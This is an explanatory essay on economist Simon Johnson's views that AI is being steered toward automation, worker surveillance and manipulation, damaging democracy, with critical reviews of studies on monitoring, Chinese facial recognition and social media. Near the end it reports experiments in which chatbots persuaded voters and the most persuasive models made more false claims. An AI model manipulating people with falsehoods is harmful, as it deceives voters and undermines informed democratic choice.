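# Simon Johnson on AI, surveillance, misinformation and threats to democracy

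## How Johnson connects technology, power and democracy

Simon Johnson is a British-American economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies why some countries grow rich while others stay poor. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in economics with Daron Acemoglu, also of MIT, and the political scientist James Robinson, for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. In recent years he has turned to artificial intelligence. He argues that a small number of companies and governments are steering the technology towards replacing, watching and manipulating people, and that this damages the democratic politics through which people could choose a different course.

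The argument grew out of Johnson's earlier work on institutions and finance. Institutions are the laws and political arrangements that settle who holds power and who keeps the gains from growth. The puzzle behind that work, he told the podcast host Jon Hartley in 2023, was that technology could in principle have flowed freely to poor countries and made them rich after the colonial empires collapsed, but in many places it did not. In finance, Johnson was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from early 2007 to the end of August 2008, just before the global financial crisis broke. He then became a prominent critic of the big American banks, writing an article in *The Atlantic*, "The Quiet Coup", and a book with James Kwak, *13 Bankers*. Both are listed in his staff profile, MIT Stone Center's *Simon Johnson*.

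The 2016 American election prompted *Power and Progress*, the 2023 book in which Johnson and Acemoglu set out their case about technology. Johnson recalled in a podcast interview, *Our Thousand-Year Struggle over Technology and Prosperity*, that the election made them ask why the internet had failed to deliver what they had hoped for and had created new problems instead.

Johnson wrote most of the relevant texts with Acemoglu: the book, the articles drawn from it and a set of lecture slides. These texts do not separate Johnson's ideas from Acemoglu's, so both men share the credit for them, but the comparison between technology companies and banks comes from Johnson's own interviews.

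### Four ideas from *Power and Progress*

The first idea is the *direction of technology*, meaning the uses people develop it for, such as replacing, helping or monitoring workers. Acemoglu and Johnson treat this as a choice. One of their examples, in MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023), is from medicine. Developers can build AI to do the radiologist's job, or they can build tools that let home health care workers do more than they can now. Both would be progress in AI, but they would affect health care workers very differently.

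Acemoglu and Johnson reject the belief that technical progress helps everyone in the end, which they call the *productivity bandwagon*. If it were true, the direction of progress would hardly matter. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023), written for a general audience, explains their reasoning by distinguishing average from marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is what one additional worker would add, which is what matters to a firm deciding whether to hire. If a warehouse owner installs machines that let 20 packers ship the 1,000 parcels a day that used to take 100, output per worker rises from 10 parcels to 50. But a twenty-first worker might add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or offer higher wages.

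In *Power and Progress*, the lecture slides that accompany the book, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) use the medieval windmill as their historical example. It raised productivity, but the aristocracy and clergy took the benefit while the peasants remained forced labourers. The slides also describe a case where workers did gain. Electrified car factories in early twentieth-century America created new tasks, which raised what each extra worker could add. Unions then grew strong enough to win workers a share.

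Unions of that sort are an example of *countervailing powers*, the organised forces that can check whoever controls a technology. Other examples are civic groups, courts and elected governments. The slides show the United Auto Workers' strike of 1937, and Johnson considers such episodes very important. He said in the podcast interview that countervailing power is "probably the only thing that's worked in the past" against the monopolies that grow up around new technology. His examples included railways, oil and cars.

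The last of the four, the *AI illusion*, is Acemoglu and Johnson's name for a belief they find throughout the tech industry, that machine intelligence designed by a gifted few should take over work and decisions from everyone else. *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, an extract from the book, illustrates this belief with a venture capitalist who thought most fears of AI were overblown. The investor wanted to keep building AI into daily life, since people may stop fearing a technology only once it has faded into the background. Under this approach, the industry can wait for public worry to pass without answering it. Acemoglu made the political point more bluntly in *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity* (2023), an episode of the podcast Democracy Paradox. He said that if geniuses design machines that collect all the data and make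 better decisions for people than they make for themselves, the model is fundamentally anti-democratic.

### The loop

Acemoglu and Johnson write in the book that the present path of AI is bad for both the economy and democracy, and that the two problems "reinforce each other".

Johnson's argument starts with a small group choosing the direction of technology, though he does not suppose a conspiracy. In a June 2025 interview with Bruce Edwards for the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*, he described the heads of the big technology companies as highly educated, mostly white and mostly male, and thought it natural for them to invent things that suit people like themselves. He objects that so few perspectives count. He thinks everyone else goes along with this partly out of deference and partly because many people, including economists, think of technology as something that happens to them.

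Those few then favour automation, surveillance and data collection. Their motives include profit and the AI illusion, but Johnson has lately stressed a third, control. He told Enda Curran (2026), in *AI threatens jobs with dignity, says Nobel-winning economist*, that firms often adopt AI because it gives them more control over the flow of work; productivity may not rise much, but managers can "keep a grip on the workers". Self-checkout tills are the standard example. Acemoglu and Johnson call them "so-so automation" because they pass the scanning to the customer and save little, yet they still shift the balance of power between shop owners and staff.

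Changes at work also affect politics. Workers whom machines can easily replace have less bargaining power and weaker unions, while those who gain from the technology have money to spend on influence. Johnson also sees a less direct effect. He told Edwards that when less educated people feel left behind, their anger feeds forms of populism. When Brancaccio (2024) asked him in *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on AI and the workforce* whether an economy that voters see as failing erodes democracy, he agreed at once and said the erosion had been going on for some decades. Social media that reward outrage and governments that use AI to watch their citizens further reduce the public's power and its capacity to argue about what it wants. The next choice about technology therefore meets even less resistance than the last, and the cycle repeats.

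The economic link has the most evidence behind it, though most of that evidence concerns older technology. The wage data in the slides come from Acemoglu's research with the economist Pascual Restrepo on automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016, before generative AI. Klein (2023), in *The Social Bias of Technological Change*, quotes the book's strong claim that a "new social bias of technology" is the most important driver of rising inequality in America. But in the slides, Acemoglu and Johnson also blame the problems of the digital age on a change in corporate thinking and the erosion of workers' power. Their examples are Milton Friedman's 1970 doctrine that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits and the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, neither of which has much to do with computers. Unions could have lost ground for political and legal reasons,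 and their weakness could then have shaped the direction of technology. A loop allows for causes in both directions, but that makes it hard to say how much of the damage a different kind of AI would undo.

Acemoglu and Johnson accept that automation can raise employment when the productivity gains are large enough, as when cheap cars created work in oil, steel and retail. Their economic pessimism therefore depends partly on AI being a so-so technology, or on its gains arriving without new tasks for people. In April 2026, Johnson still thought that talk of a productivity boom was "a bit exaggerated". If he is wrong, the link from AI to inequality is weaker, though it may not disappear. The political half of the loop could still hold, because a very productive technology can leave its owners with more money and influence than a mediocre one.

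### Democracy as casualty and cure

In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, the loop is hard to break because AI is eroding the freedoms people need to correct it, at the time they need them most. Their remedy has three parts: change the story people tell about technology, build countervailing powers, and use those powers to redirect innovation towards tools that help people. All three require people to be free to argue and organise. Acemoglu and Johnson write that countervailing powers "are hard to come by without democracy", which is why they expect no robust dissent in China soon.

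The authors think people can still redirect technology, although the loop, taken to its extreme, would leave a society deep enough in it no way out. Their main evidence is the campaign for HIV research. In the late 1980s AIDS patients had no strong organisations and few defenders in national politics, and very little research was under way. Activists such as the playwright Larry Kramer changed how the public saw the disease. Campaigners then organised and demanded research money, against resistance from politicians and some leading scientists, and by the late 1990s there were drugs that slowed the infection. The authors' other example is renewable energy.

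The HIV story shows that an unpopular group can change what scientists work on, but it is an imperfect model for AI. Drug companies stood to make money from HIV treatments, so the campaigners were pushing the industry towards a new market. People who want less surveillance or data collection are asking very large companies to give up an existing market. Renewable energy is a closer match because the incumbents there had something to lose.

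Johnson's own reason for hope is more general. He told Evan Nesterak in *A Conversation with Simon Johnson about Technology and Prosperity* that "this is not the 1750s" and that Americans are educated, can vote, and can debate what they want technology to do. But he estimates that British workers needed about a hundred years to get a share of the gains from the Industrial Revolution, and he has called a wait of two or three generations unacceptable today.

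The loop can in principle also run the other way. In a 2023 newspaper article quoted in MIT Sloan's *What is machine usefulness?*, the two economists argued that AI designed to empower workers would also strengthen the "social forces that can stand up to big tech companies". Johnson's views on jobs are therefore closely tied to his views on democracy. He sees a better tool for a nurse or an electrician as also a small contribution to the balance of political power. He would also reduce concentration directly, and likes the economist Kim Clausing's idea of a surcharge on very large corporate profits (he suggested a threshold of $10 billion a year). The surcharge would give shareholders a reason to break a company up, so more people would decide where technology goes.

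### The comparison with finance

Johnson says he had a "ringside seat" at the IMF as the 2008 crisis built up, and he sees clear parallels with the technology industry now. "A lot of deference was shown to the 'smartest guys in the room,'" he told Edwards, "and bad things happened." He did not say who had deferred, but he probably meant regulators, since he said in the 2023 podcast that the prevailing view at the time was that finance could do no wrong and bankers could take on as much debt as they liked.

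Before 2008, it was easy to assume that people who understood complex securities also understood what those securities would do to the economy. Johnson thinks many people now make the same assumption about those who build AI. He is encouraged by how finance changed after the crash, when people came to accept that investors may gamble with their own money but need tighter limits when their losses could bring down the whole system. Rules and behaviour changed, and Johnson believed this was part of the reason the banking troubles of 2023 were much milder than the 2008 crisis.

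But it took a crash to discredit the bankers. Banks failed within weeks of one another, and governments could count the losses. If AI harms democracy in the way Johnson fears, the harm will be gradual and people will dispute its causes for years, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that the old vision has failed. Johnson seems aware of this. He told Curran that with social media, the thinking was to let the companies get on with it and fix any problems later. By then, people had formed habits, and the companies had become powerful and were putting money into politics. He wants the argument about AI to happen before that point. The history of finance supports his point about the danger of deference, but it doesn't show that AI companies will do comparable damage.

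### Adviser to the British government

Johnson can now press some of these ideas from an official position. In December 2025 the British government named him an "AI Ambassador", an unpaid role advising it on using AI to create good jobs and spread prosperity. On 8 June 2026 it announced that he would chair its new AI Economics Institute, a joint research body of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute, which does not set policy, is meant to supply the evidence on which departments base their decisions, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026).

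The AI Economics Institute's research programme covers the economic half of Johnson's argument but not the political half. The UK government's prospectus for the new body, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), lists productivity, labour markets, market structure, trade and the distribution of income. One of its questions comes directly from Johnson's recent work and concerns the conditions for "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that makes workers more capable and more valuable. Another is about market concentration, the closest the document comes to the subject of power. It does not contain the words surveillance, misinformation or democracy.

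This does not indicate that Johnson changed his mind. An economics institute that answers partly to the Treasury was likely to focus on economic questions, and two months before the announcement he compared the present to the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of American industrial monopolies, and told Curran to expect "a struggle over democracy and democratic control". Since the appointment, however, he has publicly emphasized work. When Wong (2026), in *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' risks*, asked him how AI would change the job market, he talked about routine white-collar tasks and people at the start of their careers.

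The institute also fits a proposal from 2023, when Acemoglu and Johnson called for a consultative AI division within government to give officials their own expertise and help them make better, quicker decisions. Such a division would itself be a modest countervailing power. Yet the institute will depend in part on the companies it studies, because they hold most of the information about how people use AI. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed a joint statement with the government promising to collaborate closely and share insights about that use.

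## Surveillance of workers and citizens

Johnson's fullest statement on surveillance is a short article, *Will Democracies Stand Up to Big Brother?* (Johnson, Acemoglu and Barmack, June 2023). It treats the monitoring of warehouse workers and surveillance in a police state as versions of one problem. AI-enhanced surveillance means using AI to identify, track or score people from images, movements or data. It helps those in charge make others do what they are supposed to do, whether that means working at the pace management considers most productive or obeying the law and whatever else the state demands. Johnson and his co-authors accept that this technically counts as "higher productivity", but they expect most people to gain nothing from it.

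The word "productivity" covers two rather different things here. A firm has more to sell when its staff stop slacking, but a government has no extra output when its citizens obey. Whether their obedience is good depends on the rules. Most people, for example, want the police to enforce the laws against burglary. So the argument depends on whether workers and citizens have a say in the rules, which is again a question of countervailing powers.

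### Monitoring at work

The article's workplace example is Amazon, which requires delivery workers to download an app called Mentor that scores their driving in the name of safety. Some drivers report that it tracks them even when they are not working. Johnson and his co-authors also cite an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that the share of large employers using digital tools to track workers had doubled since the start of the pandemic, to 60%. Gartner expected it to reach 70% within three years.

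Those three years ended in mid-2026. The forecast looks about right, although the newer figures measure different things. According to IT Brew's *When monitoring employees, be ready to answer* (2026), 69% of respondents to a Gartner survey published in September 2025 said their organisation monitored them. This is a share of workers, while the forecast was about employers. In an OECD survey, 90% of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. These tools include software that only assigns tasks. A survey covered in ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control* found that employers tracked only a quarter of staff at large firms.

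Monitoring is common, but the 2023 article's claim that companies watch employees' "every move" is harder to support. In the Gartner survey, only 35% said their employer examined what they did on devices such as laptops and phones.

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (February 2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson present workplace surveillance as the opposite of pro-worker technology and far more harmful than automation. They accept that firms need some monitoring, but worry about monitoring so aggressive that people are afraid to take a lunch or bathroom break. One example is the call-centre company Teleperformance in Colombia, which has used AI to analyse video and audio from its employees' homes. The system logs people as "idle" if they don't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sends managers screenshots when it detects someone eating at their desk or looking at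 a phone.

The 2026 paper compares two apps, Empowerment Companion and Amazon Flex. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their work orders and uses computer vision to confirm that they have finished each task. Amazon uses Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss some of its drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that there is little technical difference between the apps. They classify Empowerment Companion as potentially pro-worker because its designers wanted to support workers' autonomy, while Flex appears to be meant for central control. They cannot say which design will win, or whether employers will eventually find Empowerment Companion more profitable as a monitoring tool. This fits Johnson's view that people choose what a technology is for, and it means that the choice remains open after the developer releases the product.

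Johnson's objection covers how workers are treated as well as how much they are paid. *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, by Acemoglu and Johnson, compares today's workers to the English handloom weavers, many of whom had run their own small businesses from their cottages. The weavers told Royal Commissions that they hated both factory discipline and factory wages. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that people who keep their jobs through the current wave of automation will face "increasingly demeaning forms of surveillance and control".

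### How monitoring can lower pay

Acemoglu and Johnson write in *Power and Progress* that closer monitoring of workers puts downward pressure on wages. One reason, according to the 2026 paper, is that managers who can enforce compliance have less need to encourage effort through generosity or goodwill, so they can share less of the profit.

A standard model from labour economics, which is not Johnson's own, makes this reasoning explicit. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published it in 1984, in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. In a simplified version with a single period, a worker earns a wage w, and making an effort costs the worker e. The employer catches a slacker with probability q and fires them, leaving them with b, the value of their next best option. Working is worth w − e. Slacking is worth (1 − q)w + qb. The worker makes the effort only if the first is at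 least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

w ≥ b + e/q

Suppose the worker's alternative is worth $15 an hour (b) and effort costs the worker $2 an hour (e). If the employer catches one slacker in four (q = 0.25), it has to pay $15 + $8 = $23 an hour. If monitoring software raises q to 0.8, it only has to pay $15 + $2.50 = $17.50. The worker works equally hard in both cases, so output is the same and the employer keeps the $5.50 difference. After subtracting the cost of effort, the job is worth $6 an hour more than the alternative without the software, but only 50 cents more with it.

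The numbers are only an illustration. The model treats the worker's alternative as fixed, but cheaper labour may lead firms to hire more people, which would make other jobs easier to find. It leaves out unions, minimum wages and bonuses for workers whom better measurement shows to be good at their jobs. It also assumes that workers don't mind being watched and, in its simple version, that the software never accuses the innocent. If the employer wrongly fires hard-working people with probability f, the required wage becomes b + e/(q − f), which is $19 when f is 0.3. Bad software saves the employer less because hard work does less to protect a worker's job.

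The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, warned in *Digital Surveillance* (2025) that flawed productivity benchmarks could lead to lower pay, discipline or dismissal for some workers. The GAO reviewed 122 studies and interviewed 11 organisations, according to HR Dive.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite no wage data for their claim about surveillance. Their closest evidence is that firms tend to automate tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere, which hurts those workers' earnings. Employers plausibly use monitoring in the same way, but this is an analogy with automation.

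Daniel Ravid and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022), found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but found that it increased stress. In Gartner's survey, employees who felt overmonitored were up to 24% less inclined to stay. If these results hold generally, many employers are paying for software that does not deliver even the narrow kind of productivity Johnson and his co-authors concede, though managers who mainly want control might buy it anyway.

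Johnson and his co-authors concede that surveillance can improve safety, for example by watching for active shooters. The GAO also found that monitoring can make workers feel safer or more anxious, depending partly on how open employers are about what they collect. But in a survey of American workers by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), those under more intensive productivity monitoring reported more pressure to work at an unsafe pace and more injuries. The survey doesn't show whether monitoring caused these problems, since fast and dangerous workplaces may also be the ones that monitor most.

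### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence for Johnson's claim about governments comes from China, where he and his co-authors say the state has increased surveillance "to an unprecedented degree" to suppress dissent. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition suppresses dissent. They compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats from news reports between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition firms.

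When unrest rose by one standard deviation in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province), the local police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits went to desk jobs.

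It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because places with a lot of unrest buy more of it, which could make it look useless in a simple comparison. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. On days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help determine whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture. If facial recognition works, weather that favours unrest should lead to less unrest where the police already have plenty of the technology.

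They found that a stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. AI and cameras together cut it by half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools also made no clear difference, which is evidence against the idea that technologically advanced local governments simply have calmer populations.

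The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The police also chose where to buy, so other differences between prefectures may still explain part of the result. The data record unrest that reached the news, and the state controls the media, although the researchers argue that censors mostly leave local unrest alone.

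Beraja and colleagues also found that after winning a first security contract in an area with high recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. These firms also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contracts came from other public bodies in areas with similar unrest. The researchers conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, but they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability or that repression is the main source of its innovation.

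Johnson and his co-authors go further, expecting autocracies to have cameras everywhere, "facilitating as much repression as the regime sees fit to use". *AI-tocracy* provides evidence that facial recognition prevents some local unrest. Acemoglu and Johnson's forecast of no robust dissent in China depends on the much larger claim that it can stop an organised opposition from forming. The 2023 article also wrongly credits generative AI with making facial recognition accurate. The Chinese purchases studied in *AI-tocracy* date from 2013 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

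The findings on innovation are awkward for the research tradition that made Johnson famous. In *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China* (Hendrix, 2026), the political scientist Jennifer Lind said scholars had relied on the Nobel-winning work on institutions when they insisted that an authoritarian China could not innovate. She thinks China has managed it by accepting somewhat slower growth in return for political control. If she is right, democracies can't count on repression to hold back Chinese technology, which strengthens Johnson's case for responding to it. His more recent comments on China have had a different emphasis. The headline of his July 2026 interview with Wong was about the country's "over-automation" problem.

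### Exports of surveillance technology

Johnson and his co-authors also accuse China of exporting its methods, and write that the technology of oppression has become cheaper "everywhere and all at once". In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

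Beraja and colleagues found that China's exports of surveillance AI go disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. They did not find this bias in American exports of surveillance AI or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. These governments are also more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases tend to coincide with a wider decline in their political institutions. The researchers read this as a sign that the buyers want the technology for repression. But a sales announcement can't show how a police force used the product. The purchases also may not have caused the political decline, since a government that is already dismantling its courts may buy cameras as part of the same plan.

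The data do not fit Johnson's picture of two blocs neatly. Mature democracies signed an average of 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. The second figure is high only relative to how little other advanced technology those countries import.

### Elected governments

Acemoglu and Johnson write that AI provides tools for repression "to both authoritarian and democratically elected governments". Their American example is Clearview AI, a company that sells face-search software to the police. Citing the *New York Times*, they say that Clearview collected facial images without consent and aimed to build tools to identify illegal immigrants and people likely to commit crimes. They quote an investor in a facial-recognition start-up who thought that the technology "might lead to a dystopian future or something" but that nobody could ban it. Acemoglu and Johnson reply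 that limiting surveillance and data collection does not mean banning technology.

Clearview's later history gives them some support. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union used an Illinois privacy law to win a settlement that barred the company from selling its face database to most private businesses in the country. This is an example of countervailing power, and it did not require a ban on facial recognition. But police forces, the customers who matter most to Johnson's argument, could still use Clearview outside Illinois.

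In 2026 a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the same issue more directly. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month before that ruling, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm,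 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

The dispute shows that an elected government was unwilling to let a supplier rule out the use of Claude to watch Americans, though it is not evidence that the Pentagon used Claude this way or planned to. It also shows how much depends on the courts, which reached different conclusions within weeks.

Good evidence shows that democracies are acquiring surveillance tools, but the evidence that these tools are already making them repressive is much weaker. Beraja and colleagues found no erosion of electoral institutions in mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI. Strong institutions may explain this, in which case the danger is greatest where those institutions are already weakening.

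### Johnson's remedies

Johnson and his co-authors would limit patents on surveillance technologies. Venture capitalists hesitate to fund companies without strong intellectual property, so more of their money should go to other kinds of AI. The main problem with this proposal is that patents also stop people from copying inventions. Without them, fewer firms might develop new surveillance tools, but the existing ones could become cheaper and spread faster. Patent examiners would also have to identify surveillance technology in advance, which is difficult if Amazon Flex and Empowerment Companion are technically so similar. The limits would also have little effect on Chinese firms that depend on police contracts.

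They propose requiring employers to disclose any AI they use to track or punish workers and to explain how it reaches its recommendations. Anyone fired on the advice of an AI could contest the decision. This would be a real change in the United States. According to Biometric Update's *Digital surveillance tools are reshaping workplace privacy, GAO warns*, federal privacy law does not cover most digital monitoring, including keystroke logging and location tracking, and the Trump administration has withdrawn or paused earlier federal guidance.

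Johnson and his co-authors acknowledge that even developers do not understand how many of these systems reach their conclusions. A larger difficulty is that knowing about surveillance does not give workers the power to refuse it. In the wage model, monitoring lowers pay because workers know the employer is likely to catch them. A right to contest dismissals could correct mistakes, but restoring the $23 wage would require limits on the monitoring itself, or enough bargaining power for workers to claim a share of what the employer saves.

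The most ambitious remedy is for democracies to allow imports only of products that fully comply with surveillance safeguards. Johnson and his co-authors argue that the United States and Europe opened their markets to China in the 1990s and early 2000s partly in the hope of making it more democratic, but that export-led growth strengthened the regime instead. They do not want to repeat the mistake by buying goods from places where employers watch workers in ways democracies would not tolerate.

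But democracies tolerate a great deal of surveillance themselves. American managers report more use of software to direct, monitor or evaluate workers than managers in any other country in the OECD's comparison, and a country that demanded safeguards from exporters that it did not apply at home would look protectionist. Inspectors would also struggle to check how a supplier's subcontractors treat their staff. Even if the rule worked, it would protect people in export factories and do little for a protester whom the police identify from a street camera. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) call for carefully designed regulation of the technology itself, so that facial recognition can spread without helping autocrats.

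Johnson seems to have moved towards domestic rules. His 2026 paper with Acemoglu and Autor has nine policy proposals, which don't include the patent limits or the trade restrictions. Under the heading of worker voice, the three economists suggest that health and safety rules may need to limit intrusive surveillance.

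## Advertising-funded social media and misinformation

Unlike employers and police forces, which watch people to control what they do, Google and Facebook watch people mainly to sell advertising. But in *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson call the current path of social media almost as pernicious for democracy as government censorship of the internet.

### From free services to outrage

In their account, a company offers a free service, records what people do on it, and uses those records to target ads at each person. Advertisers pay more for ads that reach likely buyers. The company can also show more ads to people who stay longer and react more, so its revenue rises with engagement, and it trains its algorithms to predict what will hold each user's attention. Posts that make people angry, envious or afraid often hold it, and a false story can be more enraging than a true one because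 its author can invent the details. The algorithms can therefore promote misinformation even if nobody at the company wants them to.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had no plan to sell ads when they built their search engine. According to the book, the investor Andy Bechtolsheim saw in 1998 that ads could pay for it, and wrote them a cheque for $100,000. In 2000 Google launched AdWords, which auctioned the most visible places on the results page at prices that depended on advertisers' bids and the number of clicks. Google later used what it knew about each user to target ads, so someone who had looked at Caribbean beaches would see ads for flights and hotels. Gmail and Google Maps, both free, supplied more data.

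People can spend hours on a social network, much longer than a search takes. Facebook's first big attempt to profit from this was Beacon, a 2007 programme that showed people what their friends had bought on other sites. The company dropped it after an outcry over privacy. In 2008 Facebook hired Sheryl Sandberg, who had run Google's AdWords. The Like button then showed the company what people enjoyed and encouraged them to come back for more approval. Algorithms arranged each person's news feed to keep them reading and to put ads where they would earn the most.

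The book's most direct evidence that accuracy can cost a platform money comes from the weeks after the 2020 American election. Facebook changed its feed to stop promoting misleading stories and untrustworthy sites, and false and hateful posts stopped going viral. By the end of December it had reversed the change. Acemoglu and Johnson say this was largely because the company's own tests showed that less enraged users spent less time on the site. Their account relies on the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang. Facebook might have ended an emergency measure anyway, but the tests suggest it knew that keeping the change would reduce the time users spent on the site.

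Research on ranking supports part of this account. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* reports that work inside and outside Facebook has found that ranking posts by how likely people are to reshare them leads to more divisive content. This does not show that divisive feeds change what people believe, and the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* describes three-month experiments that did not notably affect attitudes.

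The ad model gives companies a motive to spread outrage, but they can still promote less of this material while relying on ads. The book describes how YouTube and Reddit restricted extremist content under public pressure without changing their business models. YouTube's owner says its changes cut views of "borderline" videos by 70%. Facebook's parent company, Meta, earns over 95% of its revenue from digital ads, yet *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents that Facebook made news less visible over that period.

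### Evidence of harm

The studies that Acemoglu and Johnson rely on measure several kinds of harm, and most of them are not about misinformation.

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's staged opening to American colleges between 2004 and 2006 in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They compared students whose college had just gained access with students whose college did not yet have it. Access to Facebook worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimate is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. More students also reported that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

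This is strong evidence about wellbeing, but it fits poorly with an argument about advertising, because Facebook reached these students before it hired Sandberg, added the Like button or built most of the systems blamed in the book. Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers, which they could also do on a subscription-funded network.

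Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited Facebook users who were willing to give it up for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections for less than $102, and paid a randomly chosen group to do so. Those who left gained about an hour a day, saw more of their friends and family, and reported slightly higher wellbeing (0.09 standard deviations). They also knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised. The book stresses that participants went back to Facebook afterwards, but several weeks later they were using it about a fifth less than the control group, so the habit was easier to break than the book implies.

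In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that after Donald Trump began his first presidential campaign, anti-Muslim hate crimes rose more in counties where more people used Twitter. Such counties might differ in other ways, so they used the 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas, where Twitter first became popular. Counties where the festival's followers joined Twitter at that time still had more users years later and also saw a larger rise in hate crimes. Trump's tweets about Muslims were followed by more anti-Muslim posts and crimes.

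This is good evidence that social media can help turn hatred into violence, but weaker evidence about the role of engagement algorithms. People could see Trump's tweets just by following him or someone who reposted him. Acemoglu and Johnson concede elsewhere in the book that algorithmic promotion matters less on Twitter than on Facebook or YouTube.

Myanmar is their most serious case, and it involved both hatred and misinformation. Facebook had 22 million users there in a population of 53 million, but only one employee who monitored the country and spoke Burmese. Officials and extremist monks used the site to spread false claims about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Activists warned the company from 2014, and its eventual response included stickers urging people to think before they shared. When users put these on hateful posts to flag them, the algorithm counted the stickers as engagement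 and recommended the posts more widely. By August 2017 Facebook had become the main medium for organising what the United States later called a genocide.

The stickers are a clear example of an algorithm spreading material that both the company and its users were trying to discourage. But Myanmar's army had often stirred up hatred of the Rohingya through media it controlled, and we can't tell from this case how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook.

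The book quotes a finding that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth", and presents it as a result about Facebook. The finding is actually about Twitter, and comes from a study of about 126,000 stories by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018), *The Spread of True and False News Online*. They found that automated accounts spread true and false stories at about the same rate, and concluded that people were responsible for the wider and faster spread of false ones. This supports the claim that false stories attract attention, but it doesn't show that advertising causes them to spread.

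### What generative AI adds

In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (March 2024), Acemoglu and Johnson predict that generative AI will worsen these problems by making individualised ads more profitable and giving platforms many new ways to provoke outrage. Acemoglu had been more cautious a few months earlier in his *Written Testimony* (2023) to a Senate committee. He called the evidence "not conclusive", but thought a reasonable reading was that AI would amplify platforms' power to manipulate.

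Johnson also wrote *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (Capraro, Lentsch and colleagues, 2024) with 32 others. This broad review focuses more on malicious outsiders than on the platforms themselves. Capraro and colleagues cite experiments in which people largely failed to distinguish AI text from human text, and in which AI wrote more convincing misinformation than people did. They also worry that AI can automate microtargeting, writing a different message for each small group or individual. They concede that some people simply ignore online misinformation, and that a conversation with an AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

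Newer experiments confirm that AI can persuade, but give less support to the worry about microtargeting. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, while tailoring its arguments to the individual had much less effect. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false. If this holds outside the experiment, the personal data that platforms collect may matter less for political persuasion than Johnson's argument suggests, but misinformation is still a danger.

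In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters towards him by about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland the effects were around ten points. These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

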